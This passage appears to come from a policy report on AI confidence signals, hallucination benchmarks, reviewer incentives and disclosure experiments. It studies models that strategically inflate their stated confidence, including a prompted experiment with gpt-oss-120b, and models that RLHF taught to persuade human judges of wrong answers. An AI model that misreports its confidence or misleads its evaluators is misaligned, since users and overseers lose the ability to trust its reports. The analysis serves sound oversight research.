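In this game, honest reporting can't be an equilibrium, meaning a situation in which no player gains by changing strategy. If the user expects even strategic AIs to report honestly, she believes every report of high confidence and blames failures on bad luck, since 15% of easy tasks fail anyway. A strategic AI can therefore report high confidence on a hard task, collect the fee and lose no trust when the task fails. The unraveling argument doesn't apply because the user can't verify the AI's claims.

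In the last round, a strategic AI has no future business to protect, so it reports high confidence on every task. Whether the user still relies on these reports depends on what she believes about the AI. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that it is honest. If she knows it is able, she can expect 89% of its high-confidence reports to be about easy tasks, so she delegates. If she knows it is weak, she can expect only a third to be about easy tasks, so she does every task herself, including those an honest AI would have done well.

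Reputation matters in the first round, but it restrains inflation less than one might hope:

- If the user trusts the AI so much that one failure won't put her off, a strategic AI inflates its confidence on every hard task, however much it cares about the second round.
- If one failure would cost it her business, the AI inflates every time when the first round carries more than about 46% of the weight in its payoff. When the first round carries less, it inflates only some of the time. It can't stop altogether, because the user would then go back to blaming bad luck and inflation would be free again.
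- If the user will lose trust after delegating whatever the result, the AI holds back only when it values the next fee more than this one.

The most trusted AI can therefore exaggerate the most. A strategic AI can also report low confidence on an easy task to avoid being tested, but this happens in equilibrium only if the user thinks fewer than half of AIs are honest.

### A language model plays the game

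Arghal and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b, a 2025 OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed, play the AI. They told it the true chance of success on each task, so any false report came from the incentives rather than poor self-knowledge. They varied the user's beliefs and the weight given to the first round, and collected about 4,000 reports. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and 98% of those it would probably complete.

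The prompt told the model that it was strategic, that its reports need not be true, and that it should maximise its payoff. The 56% therefore measures how one model behaves when given a motive and permission to mislead, and is not evidence that commercial chatbots inflate their confidence. Where the theory predicts inflation on every hard task, the model inflated its confidence on 72% of them, partly because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate. Prompting the model to state how it expected the user to respond cut its inflation by about 21 percentage points.

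In a second test, the model answered multiple-choice maths questions and estimated its chance of being right. Outside the game, its average confidence was 82% and its accuracy was 73%. The game doubled the gap between confidence and accuracy. It also made the confidence reports less informative, as the difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers fell from 28.5 percentage points to 13.9. Accuracy among answers with a stated confidence of at least 90% fell from 87% to 74%.

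Arghal and colleagues calculated that a user who took the false reports in the first test at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest AI. A sophisticated user, who knows how often the AI inflates its reports, would still suffer 71% of that loss.

Of 100 tasks, an able AI finds 80 easy, and the user gains $25 by delegating each one instead of doing it herself, or $2,000 in all. At the rates measured, a strategic AI reports high confidence on about 79 of the easy tasks and 11 of the hard ones. If she delegates all 90, she loses $45 on each of the 11 hard tasks, so her total gain falls to about $1,480. Knowing that the AI overstates its confidence doesn't help her, because she can't tell which 11 reports are false, and delegating all 90 tasks is still better than doing them herself.

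A weak AI makes about 45 false reports and 20 true ones. A trusting user delegates all 65 tasks and ends up $1,525 worse off than she would be without the AI. A sophisticated user delegates none and avoids that loss, but misses the $500 she would have gained from honest reports.

A general notice that AI tends to overstate its confidence could at best turn trusting users into sophisticated ones, who allow for the overstatement. It can't restore information that the confidence reports no longer contain. If providers do inflate these reports, only a rule about the reports could recover most of the loss.

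### What the game leaves out

The user in the Confidence Game always discovers whether a delegated task succeeded. In practice, someone who relies on a hallucination may never find out, so reputation probably restrains real providers even less than it does in the game. The user in the game also can't check the AI's work, so she has to accept it or do the whole task herself. An easy check would limit the damage from a false report.

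Other simplifications make the game too pessimistic. It has only two rounds, so the user sees at most one result before her last decision. A reviewer or regulator could compare thousands of reports with results, and would soon notice an AI that was highly confident about half the tasks it failed. The user in the game also never delegates a task just to test the AI. The AI earns a fee for every task it takes on, while a chatbot on a flat subscription has a weaker reason to win each task. The game allows only two possible reports, which rules out small exaggerations such as reporting 75% instead of 70%, although the model in the maths test could state any number and still inflated its confidence.

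Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, reach a more hopeful result with different assumptions. In their model, firms buy answers from AI developers, privately decide how carefully to verify them, and resell them. A customer who receives a hallucination leaves for good. A firm that cares only about today's sale verifies nothing, but one that values future sales enough keeps verifying to avoid losing customers. It verifies more and charges more when more of its customers have a lot to lose, as in law and medicine.

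That mechanism depends on the customer noticing the hallucination. It works better for a fake court citation, which the other side's lawyer will look up, than for a slightly wrong summary that nobody rereads. Because the market disciplines providers best where errors are already easy to detect, a disclosure duty can add more where errors are hard to detect.

### Paying people to keep checking

In a company, the person who reviews an AI's output is often not the person who loses money when it is wrong. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School showed in 2025 that motivating the reviewer gets more expensive as AI improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, an AI-assisted summary of their work, explains that reviewers have to put effort into reading outputs that are almost always right, and the pay needed to keep them doing it rises as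 errors become rarer. A company may then limit its use of AI, stop reviewing and accept the failures, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

In the example of the 1,000 outputs, the employer can't see whether the reviewer checks, so it pays her a bonus for each output that turns out to be right. Checking an output takes effort she values at $5. If 2% of outputs are wrong, skipping the check loses her the bonus only 2% of the time, so she'll check only if the bonus is at least $5 ÷ 0.02 = $250. The employer has to pay that on all 1,000 outputs, a total of $250,000 to prevent $2,000 of losses. If the error rate fell to 0.2%, the bonus would have to be $2,500.

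Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs, the pay needed to sustain any given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate. Other formulas may slow this growth, but if pay depends only on whether the final outputs are right, the required pay still rises without limit as *p* approaches zero.

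A reviewer's incentive to check depends on how often she believes the AI errs. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies how workers' misjudgement of an AI's capability affects their effort. A reviewer who thinks the AI errs on 0.5% of outputs, when the true figure is 2%, would need a bonus of $1,000 instead of $250.

A signal on each output partly relieves the problem. Among flagged outputs the error rate is 10%, so a $50 bonus is enough, and the employer pays it on 100 outputs instead of 1,000. This cuts the total cost from $250,000 to $5,000, which is still five times the $1,000 of errors that the checks would catch. But the flag makes it even more expensive to pay people to look for errors in the unflagged outputs, which contain half of them. The error rate there falls to 1.1%, so the necessary bonus rises from $250 to $450.

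The flag's benefit also shrinks if the model improves but the flag doesn't. With 2 errors in 1,000 outputs, a flag that still marks 100 outputs and catches half the errors will be right about only one of them, and the bonus rises to $500. As errors become rarer, the flag has to mark fewer outputs to keep review affordable.

Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors among the tasks and paying the reviewer for catching them. If one task in ten contains a planted error, a bonus of $50 for each one caught would earn her an average of $5 per check, however rarely the AI fails. Reviewing all 1,000 outputs this way would still cost over $5,000. Reviewing only the 100 flagged ones would cost less than $600 and save $1,000, so combining flagging with planted errors is worthwhile here even though neither is alone. The planted errors have to look like real ones, so Yin and colleagues suggest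 reusing the AI's past mistakes.

Their proof doesn't rule out a simpler scheme in which the employer pays the reviewer a bounty for each real error caught. At $50 per error, the employer would pay $500 for the flagged outputs. But the employer would have to confirm every claimed error, and as errors became rarer, the reviewer would work longer between payments.

### When someone else bears the loss

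Like the reviewer, many users bear only part of the harm from an error, even if they have no employer, because the rest falls on a client, a patient or a reader. Suppose an undetected error costs $100 and the user bears only $30 of it. Her expected loss from a flagged output is then $3, less than the $5 cost of checking, so she ignores even an accurate flag. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes the same problem on a larger scale, in which people's decisions not to check can each be sensible but together lower the standard of information that everyone relies on.

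A better or more honest signal doesn't fix this if the person who sees it has too little to lose. Liability might, but *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) finds that holding the operator of an AI system liable for hallucinations can be desirable only if it makes the operator monitor the system. In the example, raising the user's share of the loss from $30 to $40 would change nothing, but raising it to $60 would make every flagged output worth checking.

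## Measurements of whether models can flag their own errors

The economic models above assume that the provider has a useful signal and chooses whether to report it honestly. But a law can't make a developer reveal a signal that doesn't exist. Existing methods of finding errors usually do better than chance, but they work much better on some tasks than others, and nearly all of them miss mistakes that the model makes every time.

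### Five ways to get a signal

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence in each answer, but that number is also generated text. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that it may reflect "learned rhetoric rather than internal uncertainty". The method misses errors that the model states with as much confidence as its correct answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* describes a variant in which the tester shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the words "True" and "False" instead of relying on a written number.

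A tester can also ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. A model that invents a date will often invent a different one each time. Semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues' version of this method, first groups answers that mean the same thing, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. If *p* is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over the groups. For ten answers, it is 0 when all agree, 0.69 when they split evenly between two meanings, and 2.3 when no two agree. Ten answers take about ten times as much computing as one, and the method can't detect a mistake that the model repeats.

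Developers can also use a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity and predicts, for example, whether the model should answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten small open models in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*. Just before each model produced its first word, they measured how strongly it favoured answering over a phrase such as "I don't know". This measure separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.81, but the models favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. Some components in the earlier layers pushed towards an answer, and later components counteracted them too weakly. A small classifier that read these components chose correctly between answering and declining 12.2 percentage points more often.

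The unanswerable questions in those tests either had no definite answer or came with a text that lacked the necessary information. A probe for unanswerable questions may miss a falsehood that the model learned in training, because the model can still produce an answer. Deployers also can't use probes on a closed model, since only the developer has access to its internal activity.

The two remaining methods check the answer after the model has written it. In a second pass, the same model or another one compares the answer with the source. This can catch slips, but a checker that misreads the source in the same way will approve the error. Citations let a program easily confirm that a quoted passage exists, but this doesn't show that the passage supports the claim or that the model hasn't overlooked a more important passage.

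### Mistakes the model repeats

All five methods can miss an error when a model overlooks part of a document. Suppose a contract sets a notice period of 30 days, and an amendment on the last page changes it to 90. A model that overlooks the amendment answers "30 days" with 95% confidence. It gives the same answer ten times out of ten, so the semantic entropy is zero. A probe for unanswerable questions has little to detect, because the contract does contain a notice period. On the second pass, the model finds the 30-day clause again and approves the answer. Its citation quotes the contract exactly, so checking the quotation doesn't reveal the error.

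Ahuja tested models on financial paperwork and found errors that they repeated from run to run. In one task, each model compared the parties named in a document three times with a reference list that included near-misses, such as "Ltd" in place of "Limited". The three runs agreed on every item, but about 1.7% of the results were wrong, so comparing the runs would have flagged none of the errors. When the models classified clients under EU investment rules, the runs agreed on 97% of items but only 89% of the results were right, so most of the errors must have been repeated. Ahuja had set the models to vary as little as possible between runs, and allowing more variation might have caught a few more errors.

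A checker needs information that the model lacks or didn't use, such as the result of a calculation, a database record or a reader's knowledge of a relevant amendment, to find a repeated mistake. Better reporting of the model's uncertainty won't supply that information.

### How good stated confidence is

Stated confidence is the signal a rule could most easily require, but in 2026 it was often badly inflated. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked leading models to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The models routinely gave ratings of 90 or more but were right far less often than that. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rated almost all its answers 90 or more, so users could learn little from its ratings. The ratings from Anthropic's Fable 5 were more spread out.

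*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions using the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always says 50% scores 0.25. Two models beat the human tester. But the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models did not always improve on older ones. A regulator therefore can't assume that newer or more accurate models will give more reliable confidence estimates.

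A model can also be very overconfident and still rank its answers usefully. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. They removed the problems that were already solved or badly stated, and the model then tried to solve the remaining 87.

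| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (38%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The model solved nine open problems, a remarkable result, but its forecasts implied that it would solve about 54. Its Brier score was 0.35, worse than if it had forecast 50% every time. Its AUROC was 0.71, which would just pass the minimum of 0.70 that Ahuja proposes, but with only nine successes, that figure could easily be off by 0.1 in either direction. The test also made good calibration harder to achieve, because the model chose the problems and was more likely to choose those it was overconfident about.

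A developer can correct this sort of overconfidence if it has a record of results. If a model solves about 35% of the problems it rates at 80%, the developer can display 35% instead. The correction works only while the tasks stay similar, and *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence* cautions that calibration may transfer poorly to specialised fields.

### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace hallucinations to two stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Some facts in the text, such as strangers' birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the researchers expect the model at this stage to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

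Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but most tests that developers try to do well on don't reward declining. They give one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, so even an unlikely guess scores better on average than declining.

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

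*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Multiplying by the positive number 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* − *t*. Answering is therefore better than declining only when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is one point at a threshold of 50%, three at 75% (the paper misprints this as two), and nine at 90%.

Suppose a model is certain to get 60 of 100 questions right and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns nothing, guessing raises its expected score from 60 to 68. If each wrong answer instead loses three points, the expected 32 wrong guesses subtract 96 points and bring the score down to −28, so the model scores higher by declining to answer the questions it would have to guess.

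The penalty encourages a model to use whatever information it has about its own reliability, but doesn't improve that information. A model that overestimates *p* will still answer too often. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the threshold in each question's instructions, so that one model can adapt to different users. A regulator or other tester could then ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the error rate falls as the threshold rises, without asking for confidence scores.

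Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". This has begun to change. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual recall, cites their argument and penalises wrong answers. Its publisher, the testing company Artificial Analysis, now includes it among the nine tests behind its main ranking of models. The company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page also lists a legal benchmark that gives no credit to work containing a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other requirement.

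Kalai and colleagues worried that separate hallucination tests would count for little beside the main leaderboards, so including one in a main ranking matters more than publishing another specialised test. But it is only one of the ranking's nine tests. Another is a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, which was among the nine benchmarks that gave no credit for declining to answer.

### What abstention costs

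AA-Omniscience scores a model by subtracting the percentage of questions it gets wrong from the percentage it gets right, so a model that declines to answer avoids the penalty for a wrong answer but gives up the credit for a right one. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero. A year later the best score is 67, although the publisher has since removed the questions that had become too easy.

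The published "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of its answers are false. The table combines figures from the current leaderboard with those in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and converts them to results per 100 questions. "No full answer" covers refusals and partial answers, and some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

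| Model | Right | Wrong | No full answer | Share of full answers that are wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 13% | 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 7% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 21% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 4% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score because it answers the most questions correctly. But when it doesn't have the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time. Gemini 4 Argon answers far fewer questions correctly, but only about 1 in 25 of its answers is wrong, compared with about 1 in 8 for Fable. A user who can't check the answers may well prefer Argon.

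The choice depends on how much harm an error does. The net score deducts one point for each wrong answer, which is Kalai and colleagues' penalty for a confidence threshold of 50%. With their nine-point penalty for a threshold of 90%, Argon would score about 30, Carbon about 15, Fable about −30 and Opus about −90. That would move Fable from first to third and Argon from last to first. The models didn't take the test under that penalty, and some might decline more often if told about it. Even so, a single published score depends on a judgement about how bad errors are, which readers can't see from the score alone.

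Comparing different companies' models doesn't show how many right answers a model loses by abstaining, because the models also differ in knowledge. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which used the older questions, Argon gave about 11 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but also 13 fewer right ones. Comparing successive versions of one model gives a better idea. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions than Fable 5. By its figures, this produced about 1.8 more right answers per 100 questions and 1.8 more wrong ones, so the net score didn't change. The extra answers were about as likely to be wrong as right, so anyone who loses more from an error than they gain from a right answer would have been better off without them.

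A model's hallucination rate also depends on its settings. Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 11% at its high reasoning setting, but the leaderboard gives 4% at medium. A developer that had to publish a hallucination rate could report the lower figure and sell the product at the setting with the higher one. A low rate also doesn't show that a model is useful. LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, has one of the lowest rates on the leaderboard, at 8%.

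These are hard questions that test what a model remembers, so the figures don't predict how often it errs in everyday use. Letting models search the web can prevent many of these errors. But Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search fails.

### A test of checking costs

None of these benchmarks measures how much checking a person has to do. *The Checking Problem*, a study by the independent researcher Ahuja and the source of several examples above, estimated this for financial paperwork. It covers six tasks: extracting fixed details such as fees from fund documents, screening names, reconciling balances, classifying clients, summarising filings and comparing them. Four models did each task three times in each of three set-ups, producing 5,093 scored items.

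In the plain set-up, the prompt gave only the task. The second set-up also asked for the citations and stated confidence described earlier. The third added a pass in which the model checked its work against the source and corrected it. To estimate the review burden, Ahuja used half of the cases to choose a confidence threshold, aiming to leave undetected errors in no more than 1% of items. Ahuja then applied the threshold to the other half, much as a company would after a pilot.

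| | Plain | Citations and confidence | With self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items right | 96.2% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Mean AUROC of stated confidence | – | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Share of items to review | 100% | 49% | 44% |
| Configurations within the 1% limit | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Average time | 9.7 s | 11.9 s | 22.1 s |

Asking for citations and confidence added only about two seconds on average. But in the three configurations that broke the limit, nothing in the output would have warned the reviewer.

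The self-check took almost twice as long as the second set-up, didn't make the answers more accurate, and broke the limit in one more configuration. Ahuja also calculated that, with the self-check, a reviewer who knew in advance where the errors were would have needed to review 47% of the items, more than the 44% that the threshold selected. Part of the apparent reduction in review therefore probably came from skipping items that needed it. The self-check did raise the share of quoted passages that occurred in the source from 93% to 95%.

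The averages hide large differences between tasks. The models made no errors when extracting fixed details, so there were none for a confidence signal to flag. They did make errors when summarizing real filings, but the signal was almost no help in detecting them (the AUROC of 0.52 mentioned earlier).

The study's automated citation test checks only whether the quoted words appear in the document, so a real but irrelevant quotation passes. At first, the test also failed some genuine quotations because of the software that had converted the filings to text, which caused about 20% of the apparent citation failures.

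This is a small study by one person, and its results are better treated as a first estimate than as a basis for a legal standard. Six tasks and four models can't represent the range of commercial products, and differences as small as one configuration in 20 could be due to chance. Four of the tasks used synthetic documents, which made the correct answers more certain. But those documents were cleaner than real ones, so models would probably do worse in an office. The study's main contribution is its method, which a company could repeat on its own paperwork.

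### Training for approval and for honesty

Training can also change how visible errors are. Developers commonly train models on human ratings, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and a rater short of time may prefer a convincing wrong answer to an awkward right one. Wen and colleagues tested for this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After RLHF, the models were no better at the tasks but better at persuading the judges. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on reading comprehension and 18 points on programming.

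Those models are now old and the judges had little time, so the size of the effect may not generalize. Later evidence supports the broader worry that a persuasive explanation is weak evidence of a good answer. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models tried to infer authors' ages from their writing. One model gave a detailed, specific diagnosis of its own mistakes, but when it judged the texts blind, it was the least accurate of the six and the most confident. The study suggests that requiring models to explain their answers could make users more trusting without helping them find errors, though it doesn't show that training on human approval caused the result.

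Developers can instead reward models for expressing uncertainty. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* compared two ways of doing this with Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on trivia questions. The first trained the model with a version of Kalai and colleagues' penalty and produced no consistent gains. The second left the model unchanged and trained a separate selector to choose which of its answers to release. The baseline was a filter using the model's true-or-false probabilities, adjusted to match its past accuracy.

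The selector raised coverage, the share of questions answered, from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the share of those answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%. Per 1,000 questions, right answers rose from about 156 to 264, while wrong answers stayed at roughly 45. A better signal for when to abstain can therefore increase the number of right answers released without increasing the number of wrong ones.

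The improvement carried over only partly to a second set of factual questions. The selector still beat the filter there, but by the study's scoring rule it did worse than a system that declined every question. The experiment used a small model and little computing power, so it doesn't show the limit of what a large developer can do. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% hallucination rate shows that a leading model can decline most of the questions it would otherwise get wrong, at least on that benchmark.

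Prompting seems to be less effective than training. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* concludes that a prompt can bring out calibration that a model already has but can't create it. If so, a deployer can't fix a poorly calibrated model with better instructions, which is another reason to place the duty on the developer.

*CALIBER* studies how to train the confidence a model states before or after it reasons about a question. Confidence stated beforehand could help a user decide whether to ask at all, while a later statement can take the reasoning into account. This kind of training needs answers that a computer can mark as right or wrong, so it is easiest to apply in mathematics and coding, where users already have other ways to find errors.

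### Cheap checks and open-ended tasks

A user doesn't need the model's confidence estimate if an easy, independent check exists. Ahuja's models did worst at reconciling balances, getting about 80% of items right, but a short program that adds up the transactions can find every error in the total. For work like this, a rule could require the developer or deployer to run the check instead of estimating how likely an error is.

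In mathematics, a computer can now do this kind of check by verifying every step of a proof written in the language Lean. Khaitan and colleagues had all nine of the model's solutions written in Lean. The files for these and four related problems run to about 13,000 lines, which no reader has to check by hand.

A person still has to check whether the proof answers the right question. Two of the model's other answers relied on gaps in the way the problems were written. One problem allowed a certain quantity to be zero, which left the equation with no real condition to satisfy. Both answers were correct for the problems as written, but didn't solve the ones mathematicians had meant to pose. Some of the harder proofs also assumed certain geometric facts, because Lean's library can't yet express them.

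To catch such mismatches, Khaitan and colleagues had one model translate each Lean statement back into English and another compare it with the original problem. This exposed two mistakes in an earlier draft. The people checking the work must still read the statements and assumptions, but this is far easier than checking the proofs. Software tests can also miss such mismatches, since code can pass every test and still do something the customer didn't want.

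Open-ended work rarely has such a check, and it is also where stated confidence is least reliable. A summary can consist entirely of accurate quotations and still omit the most important risk. In the age-guessing test, five of the six models stated confidence that was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when accuracy was lower, and the models that made the worst errors reported confidence of 73% to 88%. A user who checked only the low-confidence answers from those five models would have been no better at finding errors than one who checked answers at random, and in some cases worse.

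Requiring a confidence score on every output would therefore make some products more misleading. A developer could justify the score where tests on similar work show that it separates right answers from wrong ones. Where tests don't show this, the accurate disclosure is that no reliable signal exists and that the user has to check all the work or accept the risk.

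## Experiments on sellers who disclose and people who read

An accurate confidence signal doesn't help if the seller obscures it or the user responds to it badly. Economists and psychologists have studied both problems in the laboratory, where they know exactly what a seller is hiding and what a well-informed buyer should do.

### Whether buyers notice silence

The unraveling argument assumes that buyers read silence as bad news. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a game. A sender, playing the seller, learns a secret number and can either show it to a receiver, playing the buyer, or stay silent. The receiver then guesses the number. Receivers earn more when the guess is accurate, while senders earn more when it is high.

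Senders showed good numbers and withheld bad ones. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough when a number was withheld, and the senders who expected this withheld more. But when players learned the true number after every round, senders moved towards full disclosure, as the theory predicts. People who use a chatbot at home get no such feedback about the test results its developer left out.

### Hiding bad news in a long report

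In *Complex Disclosure* (2018), the same three economists, Jin, Luca and Martin, studied a seller who has to tell the truth but can choose how to present it. They had 294 people play 30 rounds, taking turns as sender and receiver. The sender had to report a secret number from 1 to 10, either as a single number or as a string of up to 20 numbers that added up to it, so a 2 could appear as "2" or as "7, −9, 4". The receiver had 60 seconds to guess the number, and both players learned it afterwards.

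Senders used long reports to hide bad news. When the secret number was 1 or 2, more than 72% of reports contained at least 15 numbers, while more than 72% contained five or fewer when it was 9 or 10. Guesses were off by an average of 0.24 when the report was a single number and 1.28 when it contained 20. The computer guessed at random if a receiver ran out of time, but excluding those rounds still left an average error of 1.01 for the longest reports.

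The errors favoured senders with low numbers, who had a reason to hide them. Receivers guessed 1.2 too high on average when the number was 1, but only 0.4 too low when it was 10. A sender with a 2 could expect to earn 71% more than if receivers had always known the true number.

Receivers understood that long reports meant bad news. When Jin and colleagues asked them afterwards about reports of 16 to 20 numbers, receivers estimated that the secret number averaged 2.5. The true average was 3.6, but their guesses during the game had averaged 4.2. They seem to have been overconfident in their arithmetic. Of the 160 people who took a test of four similar sums, 34% got all four right, but 42% thought they had. The later, published version of *Complex Disclosure* gives this explanation more tentatively and says that naivety about senders' tactics could also account for the mistakes.

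Feedback helped receivers less with long reports than with silence. Over 30 rounds, receivers cut their overestimates of long reports by roughly half, but senders kept using them because they still worked. A badly drafted mandate could therefore backfire, because buyers can learn to distrust a developer that publishes no error rate but may be less wary of one that spreads its error rates over 200 pages.

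The damage in the experiment was limited, though. The median guess was right for every secret number, because adding up 20 numbers in a minute is tedious but possible. More readers would probably misunderstand a long technical document. A law that prescribed the format would remove the choice that senders exploited.

### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

Disclosure can also change the behaviour of the person who discloses. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) studied advisers who profit from misleading the people they advise. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment, in which 147 students estimated the value of six jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested a value to estimators, who saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for accuracy.

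Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate. Others earned more when the estimate was high, and in one version of the experiment the estimator saw a note under the advice disclosing this. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| What the adviser earned money for | Average advice | Advice minus the adviser's own private estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | $16.48 | Less than $1 |
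| High estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | More than $7 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration and raised the average advice by $4, so estimators would have had to discount the advice by another $4 to be no worse off. Cain and colleagues found that people generally discount biased advice too little. They suggest that advisers may exaggerate more to offset the discount they expect, and because they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports follow-up experiments on both mechanisms.

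More specific warnings may not solve the problem. In another experiment that Cain reports, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. One group read that the suggestion came from a person trying to push their answers up, a second that the person was trying to push them down, and a third that the suggestion was random. A fourth got a vague boilerplate warning. Answers moved strongly towards the suggestions, and the wording of the warning made no significant difference. Since every group received some kind of warning, the experiment can't show that warnings are useless. With about 14 students in each combination of suggestion and warning, it could also have missed a moderate effect of the wording.

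Researchers disagree about how far these results apply outside the laboratory. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge that some experiments find benefits from disclosure, but argue that those experiments often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment with advisers who had a reputation to protect. Deck and Tracy agree that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse, and add that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

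The parallel with AI is loose, because Cain's advisers chose each suggestion knowing that a warning would appear beside it, while a developer doesn't write a chatbot's individual answers. But a developer could treat a notice that "AI can make mistakes" as permission to spend less on preventing them.

Disclosure worked much better in Erlei's *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025). Four experts competed for four customers, each of whom had a big or a small problem and couldn't tell which. An expert could cheat by selling a cheap treatment that wouldn't solve a big problem, or by overcharging for a small one. In some versions, human experts could hand their decisions to a language model and choose its goal. Most chose their own profit or the joint benefit of expert and customer. When customers could see the goal, experts who chose joint benefit won business from those who chose their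 own profit, and the market became far more efficient. These gains disappeared when the goal was hidden.

Customers learned from the goal how the model would make its decisions. The note about the coin-jar adviser's pay gave estimators a reason to be suspicious, but the adviser could still exaggerate. This suggests that a disclosure is more useful if it commits the seller to something, such as a measured error rate that the seller is liable for misstating.

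### A market with good and bad AI systems

Erlei and colleagues tested what happens when buyers see accuracy figures. They asked 330 people to make 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, participants could decide themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, called "lemons", were right 15% of the time. Participants earned 30 coins for every right answer, whether it was their own or the AI system's.

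Without disclosure, participants saw only the systems' names. With partial disclosure, they saw each system's accuracy on a test. The figure was true but incomplete, because a third of the lemons did well on the test but badly on the actual decisions. With full disclosure, they also saw the quality of the data behind each system, which exposed the remaining lemons.

The two columns of success rates in the table follow from the design. Based on earlier research, Erlei and colleagues assumed that people would get about 55% right on their own.

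| Lemons among the ten systems | Success rate of a random system | Success rate avoiding low test scores | Share of decisions delegated | Coins gained from partial disclosure, per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 60% | 36.4 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% | 23.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 33% | 8.0 (not significant) |

The accuracy figures didn't change how often people delegated, so the table combines participants who saw them with those who didn't. The benefit came from choosing better systems. A gain of 36.4 coins is about 1.2 more right answers out of ten, and 23.8 coins is about 0.8. With six lemons, the figures should have changed whether people delegated, because a system picked at random was worse than a typical person and a system with a good test score was better.

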